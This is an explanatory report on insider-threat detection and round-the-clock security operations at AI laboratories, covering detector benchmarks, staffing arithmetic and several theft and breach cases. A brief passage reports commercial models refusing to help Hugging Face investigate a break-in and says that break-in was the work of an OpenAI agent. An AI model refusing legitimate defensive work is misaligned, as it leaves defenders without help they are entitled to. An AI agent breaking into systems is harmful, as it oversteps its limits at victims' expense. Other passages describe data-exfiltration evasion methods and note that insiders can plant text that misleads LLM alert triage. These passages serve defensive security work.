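*A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) compared ways of correlating records in a SIEM, using data on simulated employees. Simple rules and thresholds produced 79.72 false positives a day. Also requiring supporting evidence from behaviour, email and sequences of actions cut this to 6.32, which fits the arithmetic for combined signals. If those figures cover all 1,000 simulated employees, a company of 5,000 would get about 32 false alerts a day at the same rate.

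A low false-positive rate is useful only if the detector still catches malicious people. One detector in the same experiment, which used a general-purpose model that turns text into numbers, produced only 0.42 false positives a day but found almost none of them. Its F1 score for identifying malicious people was 0.031. F1 combines the share of alerts that are real with the share of threats found, and a perfect detector scores 1. The evidence-based version scored about 22 times higher, or roughly 0.7.

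Language models can read a day's logs as text and judge whether the activity looks suspicious. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) tested this with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o on 381 ordinary logs and four that contained insider threats. Both models found all four threats, but GPT-4o raised considerably more false alarms. One of the reported false-alarm rates was slightly above 10 per cent. At that rate, a company of 5,000 people would get about 500 false alerts a day if each person produced one log a day.

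Four threats are too few to measure how well a model detects them. A model that catches only half of all threats would still find all four about one time in 16. Accuracy is not a useful measure either, because a program that labelled every log harmless would be right 99 per cent of the time. Both models are also far behind current ones, so their error rates are a poor guide to what a laboratory could achieve today with its own best model.

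*OrgForge-IT* (2026) offers a harder test, with 2,904 records from a simulated organisation, of which 96.4 per cent are noise. An ordinary program decides what happens in the simulation, and language models write only the text of messages and documents, so the researchers know the right answer for every record. The benchmark includes suspicious logins and unfamiliar devices, which the CERT data lack. Some language models had equal F1 scores when judging the threats but differed in how often they flagged harmless baseline activity, and this difference separated the usable models from the unusable ones. About one record in 28 was still relevant to a threat, which is probably a higher share than a real security team would see.

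The explanations that come with alerts also need testing. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) examined explanations for small language models trained on the CERT data. In one comparison, the researchers retrained a 3-billion-parameter model with three other random seeds, the numbers that set the chance elements of training, and the original result held for only one of them. An explanation that an investigator gives the personnel department may therefore reflect chance in training, so the case should rest on the underlying records.

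A laboratory could still use a language model to read the alerts that its rules produce and look up the surrounding context. But if the model reads only the lines that set off the rule, it has no independent evidence and may simply repeat that copying 212 files at night looks bad. Its assessment would be better if it could also see the project plan, who owns the repository and the training jobs from the following week. The model also has to treat the logs as untrusted, because an insider can choose file names and write comments that it will read.

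### Why results on CERT may not carry over

The company and employees in the CERT dataset are artificial, although *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* calls it "a real enterprise insider-threat dataset". Programs generated the employees' routines, and the designers decided which signs each malicious employee would show. In Release 4.2, one type of thief starts logging in after hours and using a removable drive. Another visits job websites and then copies data to a thumb drive before leaving the company. A detector that learns these patterns can score well on CERT but miss a researcher who steals data during office hours through an approved program.

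Malicious employees are also far too common in the data. They make up seven per cent of the employees in release 4.2, which would be 350 people at a 5,000-person laboratory. The release includes so many on purpose, because researchers need examples to learn from, but a laboratory can't use the proportion of real alerts in the release to predict what its own analysts will see.

The simulated company does ordinary office work in 2010 and 2011. Its logs cover logins, removable drives, websites, email and file copying. They record no activity from code repositories, training clusters or AI agents, and no employee moves terabytes of data for legitimate reasons. Detection software trained on these logs would probably flag an AI researcher's normal work as suspicious.

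The CERT data and descriptions of the storylines have also been public for years. A language model may have been trained on both, which would make it score higher on CERT than on data from a new company.

A laboratory can get more relevant numbers from its own logs. It can run a new detector silently for a month, have analysts examine a random sample of the alerts and count how many had a harmless explanation. This measures false positives, but to measure missed thefts the team has to stage thefts itself, including slow ones.

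### Linwei Ding's copies at Google

Ding worked on the software for Google's AI supercomputers. On 29 January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage (Bloomberg Government, *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm (3)*, 2026). In August, Judge Vince Chhabria set aside the espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would, but the theft convictions stood (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026).

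On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to a year minus one day in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Miller reports an additional fine of $2,500, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) puts it at $25,000. Ding has appealed against the conviction.

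The verdict establishes the theft, subject to that appeal, but the jury did not have to accept every detail of what prosecutors and a witness said about how Ding avoided detection. Prosecutors said that he copied material from Google's files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. A Google security manager testified that pasting the data removed information identifying Google as its author, according to *Google Engineer Cut-And-Pasted To Evade Security, Jury Told* (Eslinger, 2026).

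A DLP rule that looks for such labels will miss the new PDF. Fingerprints of short passages might still match the text, though probably not the diagrams. The uploads may also have been less conspicuous because they went to Google Cloud, where a Google employee has many reasons to send data. Any laboratory that rents servers has this problem, and its software must distinguish the company's cloud account from an employee's personal account with the same provider.

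Ding's uploads ran from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. The indictment puts the total at more than 1,000 unique files, while prosecutors told the jury that he had transferred over 14,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). Those totals average about three and 40 files a day, respectively. Ding uploaded in batches, so some days must have been busier, but if the lower total is right, a score based on daily counts could easily have missed the uploads.

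Google had recorded the transfers all along. On about 2 December 2023, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account while he was in China, and this time Google noticed. Six days later, he told an investigator that he had wanted evidence of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Google found the earlier uploads only around 29 December, when it searched his network history after learning that he had presented his own start-up to investors in Beijing.

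An alert about one upload should automatically start a search for earlier uploads by the same account. In Ding's case, that search could have happened three weeks sooner. The search also depended on Google having kept logs for at least 19 months. If Google had deleted them after a year, it would have lost the records of the first seven months of copying.

A colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building on 4, 6 and 8 December to make it look as if Ding was at work. Google discovered this from video of the entrance. Any login from a Chinese address on those days would have contradicted the badge record and should have produced an Impossible Location Signal. Prosecutors did not say whether one appeared. Ding may not have logged in on those days, or may have hidden his location.

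Ding's lawyers argued that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents, and that Google's confidentiality labels were incoherent. They told the jury that one file marked confidential was an image of a cartoon. The jury convicted him anyway, but both points matter for detection. Opening a document is hardly suspicious when 160,000 people are allowed to do it, and DLP that relies on confidentiality labels will raise false alerts if staff apply them to harmless files.

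### Photographs of a screen

The US Attorney's Office's *Indictment* (2026) accuses Samaneh Ghandali, her sister Soroor Ghandali and her husband Mohammadjavad Khosravi of conspiring to steal trade secrets from technology companies, including Google. These are allegations, and the law presumes all three innocent. The files from Google concerned the processor in its Pixel phones, not AI model weights.

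Google's systems allegedly flagged activity by both sisters. In June 2022 they detected that Soroor, whose internship had just ended, had downloaded internal files to a personal USB drive. In July 2023 they detected that Samaneh, a hardware security engineer, had uploaded files to a messaging service. Google interviewed Samaneh, cut off her access and ended her employment that September. Each sister signed a statement saying she had searched her devices and accounts for Google material.

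Prosecutors allege that Soroor had sent over 35 files to the same messaging service before her internship ended, and that Samaneh had sent more than 300 since August 2021. Google's DLP logged transfers to that service, so if the allegations are correct, Google had records of them for nearly two years before an alert led to action. A search in June 2022 of Soroor's other transfers might have exposed the messaging route a year earlier.

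The photographs with known dates were taken after Google intervened. Prosecutors say Samaneh's phone was used from August 2023 to photograph Khosravi's computer screens showing confidential material from his employer, a chip company in San Diego. They count about 24 photographs taken between 10:30 and 11:15 p.m. on 6 December, the night before the couple flew to Iran. The FBI later seized a laptop with more than 800 photographs of screens showing material from Google or the chip company. The indictment does not divide that total between the two companies, so the total is weak evidence of how much Google material anyone photographed.

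Photographing a screen moves no file, so DLP has nothing to inspect. The company's records would show only that Khosravi's account opened certain documents. Twenty-four pages in 45 minutes is about one every two minutes, which looks like ordinary reading. The time of day and a trip the next morning make it slightly more unusual, but many honest people work late before a holiday.

Prosecutors allege that Khosravi later opened or downloaded his employer's confidential files while in Iran between about 14 and 19 December, although company policy forbade any access from there. This should have been easier to catch, because a fixed rule that checks the country of each login would flag it unless the user disguised their location.

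A laboratory can print the viewer's name and the time faintly across sensitive documents on the screen. This may discourage people from photographing the screen, though it can't stop them, and it helps investigators trace any copy they recover. It is worth doing for documents about training methods, because one picture of a few lines of code may be enough to reveal a method. Model weights don't need this protection, because a thief would need about 800 million photographs to copy a 2-terabyte model, assuming 5,000 characters a screen and two characters for each byte.

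## Keeping watch around the clock

Software can raise an alert seconds after the Sunday engineer uploads another team's files, but if the laboratory staffs its SOC only in office hours, nobody will read the alert until Monday morning, more than eleven hours later.

### What analysts do on a shift

Suppose a laboratory has analysts working all night. At 00:10 on a Saturday, they get an alert that a service account, which is used by a program rather than a person, is sending an unusual amount of data out of the servers that run a model for customers.

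The analyst on shift starts with triage, a quick judgement of whether the alert needs investigation. They check which machine the account is using, whether its owners have announced a transfer, and whether anyone approved a request for the weights that evening. After eight minutes, the analyst has found nothing to explain the traffic, so they escalate the case to someone with more experience or authority. In this case that person is an on-call incident responder, who may need 20 minutes to wake up, log in and read the notes.

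The analyst shouldn't wait that long to start containment, which means limiting the damage before anyone fully understands it. The analyst cancels the account's access and blocks the outgoing connection, but leaves the machine running because switching it off would erase its memory, which may contain the intruder's programs. When the responder arrives, they look together for other accounts and machines the intruder may control, because an intruder who loses only one route can quickly switch to another.

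A laboratory has to decide in advance which of these actions an analyst may take alone. Suppose that stopping a job for half an hour wastes $10,000 of chip time, and that the model cost $78 million to train. Stopping the job is worthwhile, on average, if the chance of a theft is above about one in 7,800. This leaves out the cost of interrupting a service and the harm a stolen model could do, but it shows that an analyst guarding weights can act on a fairly weak suspicion. Frequent false stops would be a problem because engineers would start asking for exemptions.

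At 08:00 the next shift takes over. The handover should cover open cases, explanations the analyst has already ruled out, unanswered questions, systems that have stopped sending logs, and large transfers that research teams have planned. If a case concerns an employee, the shared notes should contain only its case number, since everyone in the SOC can read them.

A few days later the team reviews the incident. It measures the time between the first suspicious record and the first alert, and works out what would have shortened it. Each change, such as a new rule or a corrected telephone number, needs a named owner and a date.

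### When intrusions happen and how long they last

The security company Sophos found that attackers deployed 88 per cent of ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files for ransom, outside business hours. The figure for data theft was 79 per cent. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) draws on 661 cases from November 2024 to October 2025 and defines business hours as 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., Monday to Friday.

Business hours fill only 50 of the 168 hours in a week, so 70 per cent of attacks would fall outside them if attacks were spread evenly across the week. The ransomware figure is well above that level, but the data theft figure is only a little above it. The evidence that attacks cluster in the middle of the night is stronger. Of 321 attacks since 2023 with a known starting time, 37 per cent began between 11 p.m. and 3 a.m., which is 17 per cent of the day.

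Night coverage seems to matter more than weekend coverage. Sophos found that ransomware attacks were spread almost evenly across the week, with slightly more on Thursdays and Fridays. A laboratory that adds daytime shifts on Saturday and Sunday but leaves nights unstaffed would still miss the busiest hours.

Sophos thinks attackers choose these hours to avoid being noticed. Some may just be working daytime hours in another time zone, since 11 p.m. in San Francisco in summer is 9 a.m. in Moscow and 2 p.m. in Beijing. The laboratory needs night staff in either case. But 84 per cent of the organisations had fewer than 1,000 employees. The figures are also probably a poor guide to insiders, who can copy files at 11 a.m. without attracting attention.

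Dwell time is how long an intruder stays in a network before someone detects them. The median in Sophos' cases was three days. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, gives a median of 14 days for the attacks it investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. The two companies see different victims. More than two-thirds of Sophos' cases came from customers whose systems it already monitored, while Mandiant investigates targeted attacks. Mandiant's median for espionage and for North Korean workers hired under false identities, which is more relevant to a laboratory worried about threats from states, was 122 days.

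In Sophos' cases, attackers stole data about 79 hours after the attack began, and defenders detected the attack less than two hours after the theft.

Victims often hear of an intrusion from someone else. Mandiant found that organisations first detected intrusions themselves in 52 per cent of cases, heard from an outside party in 34 per cent, and heard from the attacker, often through a ransom demand, in 14 per cent. A laboratory therefore needs a published security contact that reaches the analyst on shift, including at night. After Hacktron reported through OpenAI's community forum that it had broken in, OpenAI fixed the flaw in 14 hours and paid a $6,500 reward, according to ABC Color's *Investigadores afirman haber hackeado OpenAI con la IA Claude de Anthropic* (2026).

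### How many people one seat needs

A full-time analyst works 2,080 hours a year at 40 hours a week. Take away 20 days of leave, 10 public holidays, 7 sick days and 15 days of training, and 1,664 hours remain, or 32 a week. Keeping one seat occupied for all 168 hours of the week therefore takes:

168 / 32 = 5.25 people

Handovers add to the staffing needed. If each of the 21 weekly shifts overlaps the next by half an hour, one seat needs 178.5 staff hours a week, or about 5.6 people, and two seats need 11 or 12.

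One analyst per shift is rarely enough. A lone analyst has nobody to ask for a second opinion and nobody to watch the other alerts during an incident. They could also close an alert about their own activity without anyone seeing. With two analysts on shift, the SOC can require both to approve closing any alert about model weights.

Twelve people would be a heavy burden for a small laboratory, since they make up half of the two dozen security staff that RAND sets as the minimum for SL3. It is cheaper to staff the SOC by day and, at night, have software block a few of the most dangerous actions and phone someone on call. This is probably the better first step for a company with 200 employees, as long as the automatic blocks cover every copy of the weights.

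### What happens when there are too many alerts

Suppose 600 alerts arrive each day and each takes ten minutes to review. Reviewing them all would take 100 hours a day, but two analyst seats staffed around the clock provide only 48. The analysts can review 288 alerts a day, which leaves 312 unread on the first day and more than 2,000 after a week.

Even a SOC that can just keep up will be slow. Alerts arrive in bursts, and some take much longer than others. Under the standard assumptions about random arrivals and handling times, the average wait for two analysts who share a queue is:

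wait = handling time × u² / (1 − u²)

Here u is the share of the time that the analysts are busy. With ten minutes per alert, it gives:

| Alerts a day | Time the analysts are busy | Average wait before anyone opens an alert |
|---|---|---|
| 144 | 50% | 3 minutes |
| 230 | 80% | 18 minutes |
| 274 | 95% | About an hour and a half |
| 288 or more | 100% | Keeps growing |

Having analysts idle for a fifth of the night keeps the wait down to 18 minutes, so cutting staff to reduce that idle time would make alerts wait longer. Sorting the queue by urgency means analysts reach the most serious alerts sooner, provided the software ranks them correctly.

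The main remedies differ in how much work they save and what can go wrong:

| Remedy | Effect on the 100 hours of daily work | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Tune the rules to remove half the alerts | Falls to 50 hours | A thief whose behaviour resembles the removed cases goes unnoticed |
| Automate the look-ups, so that an alert takes four minutes | Falls to 40 hours | The software leaves out the record that mattered |
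| Staff five seats | Unchanged, but capacity rises to 120 hours | About 27 people can see sensitive logs |
| Hire an outside company | Moves to the supplier | Strangers to the research see the logs, and a breach of the supplier exposes them |
| Divide the day between three time zones | Unchanged | More handovers, and more offices to protect |

Tuning is the natural first step, but halving the alerts still leaves slightly more work than two seats can do. Adding automated look-ups cuts the work to 20 hours and the average wait to under a minute. Tuning also needs oversight, because an analyst planning a theft could suppress the rule that would catch it. A second person should approve each suppression, and it should expire after a few months.

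Sophos reports a median dwell time of two days for customers it already monitored and five for those who called it in to deal with an incident. These figures seem to favour hiring an outside company, but Sophos sells the monitoring, and many of the second group may have called only because they had found the trouble late. An outside company could reasonably watch a laboratory's laptops and email at night. It would find it harder to tell a normal training job from a theft of weights, and the laboratory has good reason to keep its training logs to itself.

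Spreading staff across several time zones lets them work in daylight, which should make them more alert and easier to recruit. It does not reduce the number of staff needed, because the week still has 168 hours. In summer, nine-to-five shifts in San Francisco, London and Tokyo cover the day exactly. OpenAI's job advertisement *Technical Threat Investigator, Threat Intel Engineering* mentions teams of threat investigators in the United States and the United Kingdom but does not describe their shifts. If a SOC had only San Francisco and London, working nine to five, nobody would be on duty from 5 p.m. to 1 a.m. in San Francisco, which includes half of the busiest period in Sophos' data.

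### The race between theft and response

The defenders stop a theft if they finish before the attacker does:

time to alert + wait + triage + containment < attacker's time to finish

Suppose an alert takes three minutes to appear, waits 18 minutes, and needs ten minutes of triage and five of containment, for a total of 36 minutes. A thief with an unrestricted 10-gigabit connection could copy the hypothetical 2-terabyte model in 27 minutes, before containment was complete. With an egress limit of 1 megabyte a second, the thief would have only about 2 gigabytes after 36 minutes, or 0.1 per cent of the model.

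The fastest response has to be automatic. Anthropic said its security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth suggests possible theft. A fixed block on large transfers from the weight store will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, but it does not have to wait for an analyst.

No SOC can stop the upload of a 3-megabyte archive after it starts, so any intervention has to come earlier. The Sunday engineer copied another team's folder eleven minutes before uploading it, and the repository could have required approval to copy so many restricted files. After the upload, responders investigate and try to get the data back.

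Intruders also now move through networks faster. In Sophos' cases, they took a median of 3.4 hours to first try to reach Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions. At that pace, an intruder who gets in at 11 p.m. would try to reach it at about 2:30 a.m.

Criminals also divide the work, with one group breaking in and another using the access. Mandiant found that the median time from the break-in to the second group getting access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The second group may take longer to steal anything, but a malware alert on one laptop can no longer safely wait until morning, and Mandiant advises treating such routine alerts as high priority. A SOC with 600 alerts a day can't do that by hand, but it can have software disconnect the laptop at once and let an analyst decide later whether to reconnect it. An innocent employee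 would lose perhaps an hour.

These timings come from 2025 or earlier, and attackers have better tools now. Sophos confirmed only one use of generative AI by an attacker in its cases, a faked video. By November 2026, Arghire (2026) was reporting in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* that hackers used AI-assisted tools to automate and speed up attacks. Hacktron's researchers used Anthropic's Claude in their quick break-in at OpenAI, according to CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* (2026). A laboratory should therefore measure its defences against a faster intruder than these timings suggest.

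### How average response times mislead

Security teams usually report two averages:

- **Mean time to detect (MTTD)** is the average time from the start of an intrusion to its detection.
- **Mean time to respond (MTTR)** is the average time from detection to containment. Some companies stop the clock when an analyst first opens the alert, and others when they have repaired everything, so figures from two companies may not be comparable.

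One long intrusion can dominate the mean time to detect (MTTD). If a team detects nine intrusions in ten minutes each and a tenth after 200 days, its MTTD is 20 days and its median is ten minutes. A board given only these two figures would not learn that someone had been reading the company's files for more than six months.

MTTD can also rise because the team has improved. It excludes intrusions that nobody has found, so a team that finally discovers a year-old one will report a worse MTTD than before. Software that closes thousands of trivial cases in a second each will lower MTTR without making anyone faster at stopping a theft of model weights.

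The median intrusion in Mandiant's figures lasted 14 days, but intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a hidden program that lets attackers return to a network, lasted 393 days on average. A company that keeps logs for the usual 90 days would have deleted the records of how such an intruder got in.

A more useful report would give the median and the slowest tenth of cases separately for weights, research documents and ordinary laptops, and for nights and days. It would also give the share of cases in which the team contained the incident before the attacker could have finished the theft.

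### What laboratories and cloud providers disclose

AI laboratories have published little about who is on duty at night. In its May 2025 account of its ASL-3 protections, Anthropic described central logging with automated analysis, alerts for suspicious activity, continuous network monitoring by intrusion detection systems, and decoys. It did not mention shifts or night staffing, so it is unclear whether someone is available to respond to alerts overnight. Anthropic disclosed that 5.2 per cent of its employees worked in security or related roles, just within the 5 to 10 per cent its standard had anticipated.

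In 2024, OpenAI listed round-the-clock monitoring among the conventional protections it expected at data centres, along with fortified buildings and a ban on carrying storage devices in or out. It also proposed research into remote "kill switches" that would isolate a data centre or wipe its data after a suspected break-in. OpenAI was describing what the industry needed, so this is weak evidence about its own security operations centre.

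The companies that own the data centres do much of the monitoring. They normally guard the building, maintain the hardware and monitor their own technicians. The laboratory has to monitor its own accounts, keys and programs for unusual activity. OpenAI held that unauthorised cloud engineers and data centre technicians must not be able to reach the model weights. Anthropic requires the partners that host its models to use multi-party code review, keep its systems logically separate and carry out penetration tests, in which hired specialists try to break in.

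The hypervisor, the software that divides one physical server into several virtual machines, is the easiest layer to neglect. Mandiant reports that attackers who reach it can copy a virtual machine's disk without logging in to the machine, and that common endpoint detection software often can't run on the hypervisor. A laboratory that rents only the virtual machine may find no trace of such access in its own logs, so it depends on the provider to record it. The contract should state which of those records the laboratory receives, how soon the provider must report a suspected intrusion, and whom the provider must call.

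### AI as the first reader of alerts

Language models can do much of an analyst's first ten minutes of work, such as looking up who owns an account and summarising its recent activity. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that it used its models to analyse volumes of security data too large for human analysts. In an advertisement for a threat investigator, it asks for "agentic workflows", in which AI agents carry out several steps of an investigation. Neither document gives an error rate or the time saved, nor does Anthropic's account of its monitoring.

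The most important measure is the share of real attacks that the model dismisses. Suppose that two of the 600 daily alerts are real, and the model closes 500 without human review. Reviewing the remaining 100 takes about 17 hours of work, well within the capacity of two seats. But if the model wrongly closes 5 per cent of the real alerts, the laboratory misses one every ten days on average.

An analyst who rereads a random 20 of the 500 alerts closed each day would find a wrongly closed one only about once in 250 days. Planting test alerts with known answers would reveal the model's error rate much sooner. If the model wrongly closes five out of 100 test alerts, the true rate probably lies between about 2 and 11 per cent. That estimate is precise enough to decide whether the model may close alerts about weights by itself. It probably shouldn't, because such alerts are few and a mistake could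 be irreversible.

A model may also refuse to help investigate an attack. In July 2026, commercial models refused to help the AI platform Hugging Face respond to a break-in, which turned out to be the work of an OpenAI agent. Fortune (2026) identified the models as Anthropic's. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face turned to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that had no such restrictions. Investigating an attack involves reading malicious code, which a model's safeguards may mistake for an attempt to write it. A SOC should test its chosen model on data from past attacks and keep a second model ready on its own servers, so that it doesn't have to send logs to an unfamiliar provider during an incident.

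### Four intrusions at laboratories and their suppliers

In 2023 an intruder got into the online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work and took details of how the company designed its AI. The intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models, according to *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024), a summary of a New York Times report based on anonymous sources. Executives told staff at a meeting in April 2023 and informed the board. They did not tell law enforcement because they thought the scope was limited, according to *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach* (Fox Business, 2024). The public learned of the breach from the Times in July 2024.

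The public never learned how OpenAI noticed the intruder or how long it took. The case shows that a SOC has to monitor ordinary discussion tools as well as the systems that store model weights. OpenAI's silence towards customers was defensible if their data were untouched, but its silence towards other laboratories was harder to justify because the same intruder might have broken into their systems too.

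OpenAI's own monitoring could not have caught the theft at Mixpanel, a supplier that analysed traffic on one of its websites. Mixpanel became aware of an intruder on Sunday, 9 November 2025, according to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025). It told OpenAI that it was investigating, but did not hand over the affected data until 25 November, 16 days later. OpenAI published a notice the next day and began telling users. The data included names, email addresses and rough locations, but no passwords or conversations. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and announced stricter security requirements for all its suppliers. A contract that required Mixpanel to share the affected data within, say, three days of discovering the intruder would have let OpenAI warn users almost two weeks sooner.

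The best public description of containment at a laboratory concerns an attack on 11 May 2026. Someone had planted malware in TanStack, a set of free software components that many companies use. The malware infected two OpenAI employees' devices and stole a limited number of credentials, such as passwords and keys, from the code repositories those employees could open. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), published two days later, does not disclose what first alerted the company or how long the malware had been running.

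OpenAI isolated the affected devices and accounts, ended the users' sessions, replaced all credentials in the affected repositories and temporarily restricted the release of new code. It also hired an outside forensics firm. The repositories had contained the certificates that prove an app comes from OpenAI, so the company told the public and asked Mac users to update their apps by 12 June. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had taken customer data or misused the stolen credentials.

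After an earlier attack of the same kind, OpenAI had begun introducing settings that would have blocked the infected component, for example by refusing software released too recently. The two devices didn't have these settings yet. During a gradual rollout like this, a SOC could keep a list of unprotected machines and treat alerts from them as more urgent.

An investigation can continue long after containment. The software company Grafana Labs was another victim of the attack on 11 May. Its *Post incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* says that outside investigators searched the company's logs in an inquiry that began on 1 June, three weeks after the attack. Mandiant found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the code delivered to users. Sophos found that some firewalls keep logs for only seven days by default, which is too short for such an inquiry.

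Good records of an old theft also help a company recognise stolen material when it reappears. In September 2026 someone offered code from the French laboratory Mistral for sale. Mistral denied a new breach, and the code looked much like material that had leaked in May (Amir, 2026, *Mistral denies a fresh security breach*).

Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, suffered two breaches in October 2026. It discovered the first on 6 October, when a criminal group took billing information and credentials. The second began on Friday, 23 October, at an outside cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research machines. According to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026), the intruder used that company on Saturday to reach the machines and run a program on them. Fireworks hired investigators from the security company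 Palo Alto Networks, notified the affected customers, and published an updated account on 9 November.

The breach affected people who may never have heard of Fireworks. Notion, which makes workplace software, warned that the intruders had accessed chat transcripts from fewer than 1 per cent of its customers' workspaces (Arghire, *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack*, 2026). *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that three other companies that host AI models had users' prompts stolen for months before researchers caught it. A laboratory that sends user data or unreleased work to such a host should ask who monitors the host's systems outside working hours, and have that person's telephone number.

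## Investigating a suspected insider

Once a SOC has ruled out an intruder, the insider-risk team has to find out what an employee did and why. Some cases never produce an alert. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a small audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, on 9 October, and prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept spoken conversations. He has pleaded not guilty. Most of the public account comes from prosecutors and OpenAI and has not been tested at trial.

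The team can make each choice in an inquiry too early or too late:

| Step | Choice | Too early | Too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive a lead | Whether to open a case | Office gossip becomes a file on an innocent person | Logs expire and the theft continues |
| Check innocent explanations | When to stop looking for them | The team settles on the wrong person | Weeks go on unlikely theories |
| Limit who knows | When to tell someone else | Word reaches the suspect | Nobody asks the colleague who could explain the evidence |
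| Preserve evidence | When to copy or seize it | A missing laptop warns the suspect | The suspect deletes the files |
| Widen the search | Whose records to read, and how far back | Investigators read private messages without good reason | They miss an earlier theft or an accomplice |
| Watch or cut access | When to lock the account | Accomplices disappear | The suspect takes more, or leaves the country |
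| Interview | When to confront the person | The suspect learns what the team knows before it can check the answers | An innocent person stays under suspicion over something easy to explain |
| Act | When to dismiss, sue or call the police | The company punishes someone on weak evidence | The suspect resigns and joins a rival |
| Review | When to close the case | Another device is still in place | The next insider uses the same gap |

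### From a lead to a suspect

A device behind a television might be a room sensor, an engineer's hobby project, or part of an exercise by the company's security red team. Someone on the insider-risk team should know the red team's schedule, so that one phone call can confirm or rule out an exercise. An innocent explanation was unlikely for this device because, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), someone had concealed it in toilet paper.

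OpenAI called the recorder "sophisticated". *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) identifies it as a Seeed XIAO ESP32-S3 Sense, a thumb-sized circuit board with a microphone and a memory-card slot. Hobbyists can buy these boards online, and building the recorder would probably have cost far less than the $1,000 budget RAND assumes for its weakest class of attacker.

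Examining the recorder narrowed down when it was installed. Someone had compiled its firmware, the program that runs it, on 28 September, and OpenAI estimated that the recorder was installed around that day. The firmware date gives only the earliest day that version could have been in the room. Unless someone updated the firmware over Wi-Fi, the recorder must have been installed between 28 and 30 September, a period short enough for investigators to watch all the camera footage.

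OpenAI had no camera in the room at the time, but cameras elsewhere in the office showed Alfozan near it on ten days in September, including from 2:18 p.m. to 6:30 p.m. on the 28th. An investigator would need to know how many other people those cameras recorded near the room as often. September had 21 working days, so being nearby on ten of them would be normal for anyone with a desk on the same corridor. The Justice Department says he had no authority to enter the room or join meetings there, but that does not make walking past it suspicious.

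The logs of an internal AI agent also provided evidence. Gioino reports that about six weeks earlier, according to court documents, Alfozan had asked the agent which meeting rooms held six or more people and where meetings with external partners usually took place. Information Age's *OpenAI worker arrested after recording device found in office* (2026) reports that the alleged queries also covered the leadership and executive teams' calendars.

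An alert on questions about rooms would mostly flag innocent people, such as an engineer who might be organising a workshop. The queries were probably more useful after staff found the recorder, when investigators could compare who had asked about executive meetings with who had been near the room. Fortune asked OpenAI whether the queries had alerted it before the discovery, but had received no reply when it published Gioino's article.

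Without the agent, someone wanting this information might have had to ask an executive's assistant, who could have wondered why and remembered the conversation. The agent made the information easier to get but recorded each question under the employee's account. A laboratory can reduce the risk by limiting such an agent to calendars and documents that the employee could open directly. It also has to keep the questions long enough for an investigation to use them. If OpenAI had deleted them after 30 days, the August queries would have been gone before anyone found the recorder.

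### What AI analysis contributed

In a statement that Information Age reproduced, OpenAI said its own models had helped it work out what the recorder was, trace its origin and identify the employee who planted it. A current model could plausibly help interpret firmware or match camera times with computer logs. But OpenAI did not disclose which model it used, what it gave the model, or how much its investigators had already worked out. The company also sells these models, so it has a reason to credit them.

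Staff found the recorder by inspecting the room. Most of the other evidence Gioino describes comes from cameras and logs, which investigators can check without AI. A team that asks a model to find a suspect should treat the name it produces as a lead and have a person confirm every step against the original records.

### Preserving evidence quietly

Anyone who finds a hidden recorder should leave the room before talking about it, because it may be running. Investigators then photograph the recorder in place and keep a list of everyone who handles it, so that nobody can plausibly claim later that someone tampered with it.

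OpenAI made a forensic copy of the memory card, an exact duplicate that examiners can study without changing the original. An FBI agent wrote in an affidavit that "none of the files on it could be recovered or decrypted". OpenAI and the Justice Department described the contents as encrypted, while the agent wrote only that they "may have been". The agent's wording is more accurate, because a damaged card can also be unreadable. It is unclear whether this recorder captured any conversation.

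Camera systems often overwrite footage after about a month. A system on a 30-day cycle would have overwritten the footage from 1 September on 1 October, the day after the discovery. Within hours of a serious lead, the team's lawyer should therefore order the relevant departments to stop deleting records. Investigators can request a whole floor's footage or a whole team's logs to avoid revealing the suspect's name to the people who run those systems.

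The people who need to know at this stage are the lead investigator, the lawyer, someone from physical security and one senior manager who is not a possible suspect. Executives who use the room need to move their meetings, but they don't need to know the suspect's name. The company's AI search tools must also not have access to the case file. Otherwise, a suspect could ask an internal agent whether anyone had found a recorder.

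### Widening the search under legal advice

Employers can usually search company laptops and accounts if their written policy tells staff that they may do so. Searching a personal bag, phone or home computer requires separate legal advice.

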